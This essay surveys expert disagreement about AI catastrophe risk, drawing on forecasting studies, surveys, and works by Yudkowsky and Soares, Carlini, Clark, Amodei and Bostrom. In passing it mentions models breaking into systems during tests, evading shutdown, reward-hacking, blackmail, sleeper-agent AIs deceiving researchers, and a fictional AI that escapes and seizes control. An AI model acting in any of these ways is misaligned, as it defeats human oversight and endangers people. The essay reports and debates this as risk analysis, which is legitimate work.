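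The sceptics expected people to notice dangers in time and build adequate, if imperfect, safeguards. The concerned participants thought competition would push companies and governments to cut corners. The sceptics based their view on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, as people who stress bottlenecks also assume. The concerned group started from the precedent of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

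### What would change their minds

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future and wanted real-world evidence of dangerous behaviour. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might bring the groups closer, most of them with answers due by 2030.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it were no, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and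 colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

The break-ins during tests in 2026 are the kind of real-world evidence the sceptics asked for. They aren't enough to answer the METR question, which requires all three abilities, but sceptics who meant to learn from demonstrations should be more worried now than in 2023.

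Impressive but harmless achievements were less useful for narrowing the disagreement. Participants' forecasts implied that learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems by 2030 would leave a typical pair slightly further apart. This makes sense if the sceptics already expected AI to become that good. If they did, an advocate of AI safety can't rely on the next famous proof to alarm them, because it would only confirm what they already believe.

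The sceptics' forecasts of economic growth give a better reason to doubt that they were true capability optimists. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median answer was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and the highest sceptic's forecast was below the lowest concerned participant's. The sceptics expected powerful AI but not a sudden economic transformation. Growth of 15% is a demanding test, since the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year and a new industrial revolution might not raise growth that far. Still, someone who believes that expecting transformative AI leads to concern can fairly object that the sceptics expected less transformation, or expected it later.

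But when participants considered what such growth would mean for existential risk, ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said it would make no difference. Six of the 11 concerned participants said lower. Some reasoned that if AI produced growth that fast, people must have found a way to control very powerful systems. Others thought AI that useful to the economy would be a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

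Those answers are about what people would learn from seeing rapid growth, not what the growth would cause. Someone could think the AI behind the growth is very dangerous and still be relieved that society had kept control of it so far. But the answers do show that even some people who were very worried about AI didn't treat a larger economic effect as evidence of greater danger.

### The next thousand years

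The disagreement shrank when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters over a longer time. These included extinction caused by AI, AI halving the world's population, and AI reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one disaster in the set would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
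| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because each is a separate median.

The sceptics did have some concern, if concern is measured by attention and effort. They thought there was nearly an 8% chance that AI would cause at least one of these disasters before 2100. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. Several described themselves as concerned about AI, in effect rejecting the label "sceptic".

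The project therefore offers little support to someone like Andreessen, who expects powerful AI but worries little about its risks. Its sceptics also expected powerful AI and thought extinction this century very unlikely, but they were still worried. But they had agreed to spend eight weeks on the subject, and people who find AI risk silly would probably have declined.

Past accuracy doesn't tell us which group to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about several kinds of risk that had answers by mid-2025. Even if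 one group had been clearly more accurate over those three years, its forecasts for 2100 might not be reliable.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements, and looked for patterns in their opinions. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

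Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted developers to build AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they were more worried about catastrophe.

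Of all the experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These experts don't have high expectations, at least for the near future, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that high expectations should lead to concern. Their view also depends on a forecast that progress in AI could prove wrong.

Many more, 77%, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least 19% of the experts agreed with both statements, assuming everyone answered both. These views can be consistent, because AI could cause a catastrophe before it outperforms the best scientists. Similarly, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the experts thought the risks were both overstated and worth researchers' concern.

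Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off if it behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also had the experts read a short passage, which for most was a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the forecasting project read far more and barely changed their views either.

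The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the 77% could be too high. The survey also can't show whether people who expect AGI sooner are more worried, because Field asked when we should build AGI, not when it would arrive. People who fear AGI would probably want it built later, whenever they expect it to arrive.

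### Optimists who expect harm

A much larger survey found that optimism about AI often goes with concern. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They made up roughly a third of all the researchers surveyed.

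That survey is now dated because AI has advanced so much since. More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to track the forecasts of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, alongside those of superforecasters and the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI meant AI that could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. If it arrived, the median expert expected it by 2050.

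On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Most of them (57.5%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

A few weeks later, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's overall effect and also gave the highest chance of a serious accident or attack, while the public was the least optimistic and gave the lowest chance. A simple explanation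 is that people who expect AI to do more expect both more benefit and more harm, and the public did expect AI to have less impact. But these are comparisons between groups, so they don't prove that the most optimistic individuals expected the most harm.

### A slow world and a fast one

The panel also compared the danger in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years:

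| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This survey comes closer than the others to measuring how much expecting more capable AI raises the harm people expect. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt enough safeguards to prevent one on this scale.

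The comparison probably understates the effect of capability, because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 could still become extremely powerful by 2050. The table therefore compares AI that becomes powerful early with AI that may become powerful later, not with AI that never does. This may be one reason the median expert still saw a 2% risk in the slow world.

Forecasts of lesser harms were also higher under rapid progress. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow. If progress was rapid, the median expert also expected about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

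The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either scenario, the experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with the 25% chance of disaster estimated by Amodei, whose forecast of AI's benefits is among the most ambitious published.

Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count smaller disasters. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or a less tangible harm to civilisation, so a very bad cyberattack could count even if it killed no one.

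Small differences in wording also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the probability experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. The 23% was actually the experts' prediction of what share of the panel would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and the institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their criticism of such numbers in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on the difference between 2% and 3%. The comparison between slow and rapid progress is somewhat more reliable, because if the experts exaggerate both risks by the same factor,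 the risk under rapid progress is still five times as high.

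## How concern differs from predicting doom

The experts who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid were worried about catastrophe but did not expect it. Public argument often overlooks such people. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, describes two large camps: "AI doomers", who think dangerous general intelligence is coming soon, and "effective accelerators", or "e/acc", who want to press ahead because they expect a utopia. Someone who expects powerful AI, fears what it might do and thinks we will probably survive belongs to neither camp. They differ from someone who predicts doom in how likely they think disaster is, what they think would go wrong, and how much of their worry depends on a single argument.

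### The case for doom

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest AI safety organisation, and Soares is its president. By superintelligence they mean AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their forecast is conditional, and they don't expect today's systems to kill everyone.

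Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and stand to make a great deal of money from it, and no law of physics forbids it. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted". Nobody can tell what the model will do by reading those numbers, much as parents can't tell a baby's character from its DNA. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also makes it behave as though it wants things, as a chess program behaves as though it wants to win. But the goals it ends up pursuing may be far from the ones its developers intended.

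Their main support for that last step is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet people ended up wanting ice cream and using contraception. In a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells the book's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people to make them chat with it all day. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners to human ones. With another, it prefers strange strings of characters that trigger its measure of engagement more strongly than any conversation does. In both cases, it has no use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications, which nobody could predict.

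They are equally confident that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity, because it could think thousands of times faster than we do, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons we can't imagine. We would be like cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They also think we would get only one attempt to control it. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in tests, and a craft may crash if they fail to anticipate something about the real one. Similarly, a method that controls AI too weak to kill everyone might fail on the first system that is strong enough.

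Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their title claims complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A medical miracle might save the friend, but death is overwhelmingly more likely. Alexander guesses that MIRI's probability is around 95% to 99%, and according to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist 99.5%.

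They also deny being pessimists. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they say they are more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in human goodness, expect a wonderful future if we avoid wiping ourselves out, and think people could build superintelligence safely with much more time. People can misjudge their own temperaments, but generally gloomy people would be unlikely to be so enthusiastic about nuclear power. So Hinton's suggestion that optimists and pessimists differ in disposition doesn't fit these two very well.

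Yudkowsky and Soares also don't accept that the truth must lie somewhere between the gloomy stories and the hopeful ones. They think a future in which people flourish alongside superintelligence is so specific that it would come about only if something powerful were working to bring it about. The same is true of a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Writers could fill a book with stories in which this happens, but that wouldn't make it likely.

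### Three people who are worried without predicting doom

Carlini began as a sceptic. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. He intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, so he was right, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons. The model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who warned that later models might do harm had the better argument. His story is a good reason not to assume that stronger systems will be safe because weak ones were harmless. It also shows that people who are right about a danger can lose credibility by worrying about a particular system too early.

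By 2025 Carlini had come to see AI's dangers as points on a single scale. Each needs a certain level of ability, and extinction simply needs more of it than the others:

| Harm | How good AI would have to be, as Carlini saw it in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Phishing and similar attacks on a large scale | Not much better than existing models |
| Mass surveillance | A little better |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better |
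| One person causing a catastrophe, or AI causing human extinction | Better than people at basically every task |

The lesser harms come from making existing abuses more efficient. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes a criminal hours or days of research on the victim, so it pays only when the victim is rich. A model could do the research in minutes at a tiny fraction of the cost. Surveillance has also become more efficient. In 1900 a government needed a team to follow one dissident, but by the 1950s a single official could monitor many telephone lines. Governments still need people to interpret what they record, and some of those people will refuse or talk to the press. Carlini expects AI to remove that last obstacle.

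He doesn't dismiss extinction, but he thinks it is less likely than the other harms and would come after them. He wants people who fear extinction to talk more about the nearer dangers, which the public finds easier to believe. He argues that if governments learn to deal with those, they will be better prepared for the rest.

Jack Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, described a similar combination of feelings in a Berkeley speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He defines a technology optimist as someone who thinks that people can build AGI, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it might arrive soon. This is optimism about capabilities, and Clark expects AI to go further than almost anyone else does. He is also optimistic about alignment, yet he calls himself "deeply afraid".

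Clark is afraid partly because AI systems seem to develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and they behave strangely when those goals don't quite match ours. He has a friend who announces during manic episodes that he is going to work in Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it and call tomorrow if he still wants to go, whereas a chatbot might tell him he is absolutely right. Clark sees this as the same problem as the boat that went round in circles collecting points, which he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. He is also afraid because AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors, and he couldn't rule out that it would one day have its own ideas about their design.

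Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they really are creatures. The image goes further than his evidence, which is mainly that models increasingly behave as though they know what they are. But he says his argument depends only on something complex happening inside the systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, not on whether AI is conscious.

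In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027. Every citizen is far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and the country can take ten actions in the time it takes everyone else to take one. A national security adviser would have several things to worry about:

- The country might have hostile goals of its own.
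- Terrorists might hire its citizens.
- A dictator or a company might control it and use it to seize power.
- It might trade peacefully but cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- The speed of change might do damage that nobody foresaw.

Amodei thinks it would be absurd to find nothing to worry about in transformative AI, but he also says that people can overcome the risks if they act carefully, and that the odds are good. That is consistent with his estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, although 25% is still a high risk.

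The hostile country is the only item in Amodei's list that involves AI turning against people, and he doesn't think even that has to happen in one particular way. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral principle to a terrible extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game it has to win. In an Anthropic experiment he describes, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. After cheating, it apparently decided that it was a bad person and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was allowed and would help them understand the environments. Both the problem and its solution would be hard to predict from a general theory of what intelligent agents want.

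All three moderates have worked for Anthropic, though Carlini wrote his essay the week before he started. The company benefits if the public believes AI is dangerous enough to need careful builders but not so dangerous that nobody should build it. This is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and people without the same interest, including Alexander, have reached similar conclusions.

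### One argument or several

People who worry about AI disagree with each other as much as they disagree with optimists. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something close to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave 10% to 20%; and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more than 90%. Its author, Scott Alexander, put the chance at about 33%, and by 2025 he had lowered it to below 25%.

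A very high probability of doom needs much more support than a moderate one. Kraus thinks the forecast depends on three open questions: whether alignment will prove too hard, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and whether anything that happens before superintelligence will change the outcome. If doom requires a bad answer to all three, someone who is 95% confident of doom has to be about 98% confident of each bad answer, given the ones before it, since 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 is about 0.94. For a 5% risk, about 37% confidence in each is enough. A 50% chance of each gives a 12.5% risk, which is plenty to worry about.

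Yudkowsky and Soares would object that this makes survival look like the default. In their view, there are countless ways for a superintelligence to go wrong and very few for it to go right, so the hopeful stories are the ones that require a series of lucky steps. The strength of this argument depends on how well people can steer AI. Unlike eight purple whales, AI that treats humans well is something thousands of people are trying to produce, so the comparison works only if their efforts have little effect. The experiments in which better training greatly reduced blackmail suggest that these efforts have some effect on current models, but they can't show what would happen with a superintelligence.

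The analogy with evolution has a similar weakness. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* accepts the analogy as a way to prompt intuitions but objects that the book mostly fails to address how evolution differs from AI training. Kraus points out, for example, that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, examine the results, set clever tests and change course, and that it didn't have to produce something customers would buy and regulators would permit. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for us to live happily would probably kill us, but says the book does too little to defend some of its other assumptions.

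The doom forecast rests largely on one line of argument, so disproving a single step would undermine most of it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they mostly aren't afraid of a bleak or dystopian future, as long as AI doesn't prevent us from having a future at all. If alignment were easy, they would have much less to fear, but Amodei would still have four of his five worries, and Carlini would still worry about fraud, surveillance and unemployment. The moderates' concern is therefore harder to refute, although each part of it is less alarming.

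Doom forecasters accept that concern doesn't require their forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares write that even someone who thinks the chance of superintelligence killing us is "maybe" fifty-fifty has far more than enough reason to support a strong international response. *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* jokes about a rebuttal book with a title to the effect that the odds of anyone dying are low, but there is a range of serious challenges that merit global cooperation. An optimist who refutes the doom forecast still hasn't argued against the claim that these challenges are serious.

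### The word "doomer"

Carlini thinks the public debate hides the difference between concern and predicting doom. He sorts people into four factions: maximalists, who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich; sceptics, who expect little of it; people concerned with responsible AI, who worry about things like biased parole decisions; and doomers. When the debate is only about whether AI means doom, the first three factions all answer no, for incompatible reasons. That leaves only the doomers arguing that AI is frightening, and the public ignores them because their claim sounds insane.

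Amodei wants to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, demanded extreme measures without enough evidence and provoked a backlash. He applies the same standard to AI's benefits, writing in his earlier essay that nobody should treat them as a prophecy of salvation.

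Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is using the word as a slur, to lower the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei is. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and on people who assumed the warnings were exaggerated because nobody had died yet. As for religious language, he points out that Andreessen has called AI the philosopher's stone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, argues that thinking the risk is very high isn't unreasonable just because some people who think so are sensationalist. Greenblatt himself isn't predicting doom by the usual definition, since he thinks a takeover is less likely than not.

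Amodei argues against the pessimists, though his critics think he misrepresents their view. He says that they mistake a vague theory about incentives for proof, and that the theory assumes an AI "monomaniacally" focused on one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit a wide range of human-like personalities from the text they learn from. Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the number of goals is irrelevant. An AI with the goal of making paperclips, staples and a hundred other things has the same use for our resources as one with the goal of making only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it makes the example easier to follow.

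Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals. But Amodei also doubts that AI systems single-mindedly maximize whatever goals they have, and Yudkowsky's point doesn't address that doubt. Mowshowitz tries to, arguing that power is also useful to an agent guided by virtues or rules, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would outgrow its psychological quirks. Both his argument and Amodei's expectation that good character will survive as models become more capable are predictions about systems nobody has built, and Amodei admits that nobody can know for sure whether his will hold.

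The label makes it too easy to skip this dispute. Very few people think doom is inevitable, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly leave some room for survival. A 95% forecast may well be overconfident, but showing that requires an argument about alignment or about what a misaligned AI could do, and the forecasters' manner is not evidence on either point.

### Is a moderate position stable?

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz also object that Amodei doesn't follow AI progress far enough. He asks what would happen if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared, then mostly discusses how to live alongside it. But the geniuses would include AI researchers. Mowshowitz expects them to improve their own design, solve robotics and become far more capable very quickly, so the most important changes would happen while Amodei's readers were still deciding what to do about the original 50 million. Greenblatt adds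 that evidence about current models may tell us little about wildly superhuman systems.

This is a serious problem for Amodei in particular, because he states the premise himself. He wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of models, and that in one or two years it might build the next generation on its own. Someone who expects that can't assume progress will pause at the level of human genius.

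Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried, gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They disagree about how far AI will go after it becomes powerful and whether people's ability to control it will keep up, not about how soon it will come.

Someone who expects AI capability to keep growing can maintain a low estimate of catastrophic risk only if they expect the risk from each new generation of AI to fall fast enough. As a rough illustration, suppose each generation carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is almost 40% over 50 generations and about 63% over 100. If instead the first generation carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 10%.

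Alexander's 2023 essay gives the best reason to think we could survive transformative AI. Many generations of AI that are as clever as great human scientists, and at least partly cooperative, should come before any system able to kill everyone. Millions of copies could work on alignment with all the computing power and human help we could give them, while a hostile system would have to plot in secret. Failures in these earlier systems would also show developers what goes wrong, and might frighten governments into acting. On this view, the important question is whether we get AI that can protect us before AI that can destroy us.

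The same essay describes how this could fail. Some of the helpful systems might be like sleeper agents, behaving well until they have a chance to strike. A clever enough AI with faulty goals would know that people would retrain it if it revealed them. It could give researchers a convincing but wrong solution to alignment, and each generation of AI would pass the fault on to the next. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether people can check a solution more easily than they can find one. High-school students can use calculus, which took Newton to invent, but it took Einstein to notice the subtle flaw in Newton's theory of gravity.

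How suddenly AI improves may matter even more. Carlini admits that his argument for starting with the nearer dangers "falls apart" if only days or weeks separate the first generally capable model from a superhuman one, because nobody would have time to learn from the lesser disasters. Alexander, reviewing the book two years after his own essay, finds that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on such a jump. In their story, a company builds an AI called Sable with a new technique that makes it much cleverer when it runs on more chips. Sable escapes, starts a pandemic and uses the crisis to gain control of the economy. Alexander complains that they invented a technology that produces the very jump other people doubt.

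Events so far have been more gradual than the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI might be behind a cyberattack. By late 2026, when real AI systems had solved some famous open problems, companies had investigated break-ins by their models and critics were arguing about who was to blame. This supports Kraus's view that society wouldn't develop superintelligence without noticing the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that noticing a danger doesn't fix it, and that nothing learned from these models guarantees control of much stronger ones.

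A moderate position can therefore be stable, but it needs a forecast about control as well as capability. Evidence that current models behave fairly well is enough for someone who expects progress to level off soon. Someone who expects AI to improve far beyond human ability also needs a reason to think that supervision will improve with it. Without that reason, they may have to raise their estimate of the risk, though not necessarily to 95%, because supervision might still keep up.

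### Catastrophe without a takeover

Almost everything in the doom forecast leads to one decisive event. Kasirzadeh contrasts this kind of catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Neither the harms nor the shock has to involve a superintelligence or any power-seeking AI.

The two kinds of catastrophe would spread through society differently. In a decisive one, a single system has access to factories, power grids and everything else it needs, and each success makes it stronger. In an accumulative one, separate AI systems do local damage that combines. For example, surveillance makes people afraid to speak, so false stories meet less resistance, and distrust then makes it harder for a government to respond to a financial crisis.

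Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035. Forged videos are nearly impossible to tell from real ones, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automated trading destabilizes markets. People could survive any one of these. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, years of disinformation turn the blackout into civil unrest, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

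One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread widely, but not to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. Kasirzadeh says the hypothesis needs further support, perhaps from computer simulations, but sees no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive one.

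A disaster's permanence may not matter much to someone deciding whether to worry. A blackout across three continents followed by a war would be a disaster even if civilisation recovered in 50 years. A person who finds rogue superintelligence far-fetched can therefore still expect grave harm from AI, through dangers that people already study as problems of privacy, security and fairness. Many of these dangers are also on Carlini's scale, well below extinction.

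Whether someone worries about an AI takeover or about accumulating harms doesn't determine how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone could predict doom without a takeover because they are nearly certain that accumulating harms will destroy civilisation. It's also possible to put the chance of a takeover at 2% and still be concerned about it. Harm could also accumulate without causing a collapse. Alexander thinks that even if AI never turns against us, humanity might gradually fade into the background, as kings and nobles did in the modern era.

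## What concern commits a person or a company to do

People can decide that a risk deserves attention without knowing what to do about it. To choose a policy, they also need to know what they can change and what they would have to give up to change it. A nobleman in 1700 who foresaw that his class would lose its prominence could probably have done little about it, and people who worry about AI may be in the same position.

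### A momentous change may be hard to steer

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told an audience looking for the most effective ways to do good that AI would probably transform the world, but that this alone was not a reason to work on it. They also needed leverage, which means finding something whose outcome is still open and, once settled, is likely to last. The industrial revolution suggests that even someone who foresees an enormous change may have no leverage over it.

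Garfinkel considered three things that might give people leverage over AI, and had doubts about each. Competition for AI's benefits could lead to war between great powers, which people might be able to prevent, but researchers had hardly studied whether AI would make war more likely. Early decisions about how to design or govern AI could last for centuries, as the US Constitution has. However, few decisions in history have lasted that long, and the people who made them could seldom tell what would be good for their descendants. Unsafe systems could cause accidents so severe that civilisation never recovered, but most writing about catastrophic accidents relied on imaginary examples, such as a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

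The doubt about accidents is weaker now than in 2018. AI models have broken into real organisations' systems. Developers have also greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour by changing how they train models, which gives people some influence over current models, though perhaps not over much more capable ones.

Garfinkel's standard is also unusually demanding, because he was asking about effects on distant generations. He said that even a mid-sized war might not matter much by that standard. For someone who cares about the next 20 years, an action is worth taking if it would reduce the harm by enough to justify its cost. Repairing a hospital's software passes that test even if it makes no difference to anyone in 2300.

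Even by the stricter standard, Garfinkel thought AI safety and governance were among the best things to work on. No other cause could guarantee lasting effects either, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind. But he hesitated to recommend any substantial government policy, and suggested only measures such as more expertise and better communication between governments and companies. His concern gave him a reason to do research without committing him to support a particular law.

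### The case for going faster

Some people who expect powerful AI think the main danger is getting it too late. Marc Andreessen argued for speed in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he thinks AI could bring a utopia of shared wealth and very high productivity. According to NAB Amplify, he considers AI at least as important as electricity and microchips, and thinks people have a moral obligation to develop it. He expects it to tutor children, assist professionals and speed up medical progress. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, Andreessen and Casado (2023) also discuss why the free market should decide AI's future.

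Andreessen is right that delay harms people. If AI would cure a fatal disease in 2030, putting it off until 2031 means another year of patients dying from it. But that obliges us to hurry only if hurrying doesn't create more danger than it removes. Andreessen can pass over that condition because he thinks people have greatly exaggerated the dangers. His case for speed therefore depends on rejecting one of the linking premises, and gives nobody else a reason to reject it.

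Bostrom's case is harder to answer because he accepts that the danger may be large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

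His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI could extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points for life expectancy, not levels of risk that Bostrom recommends. At a 97% risk, everyone would almost certainly die, and the average would hold up only because of the 3% chance that everyone survived and lived for many centuries.

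In practice, people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long they should wait, depending on the initial risk and how quickly it falls. The table shows some of his results.

| Fall in risk per year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 95% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
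| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

If safety research achieves nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths. If it advances very quickly, a short wait is enough. The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but steady progress.

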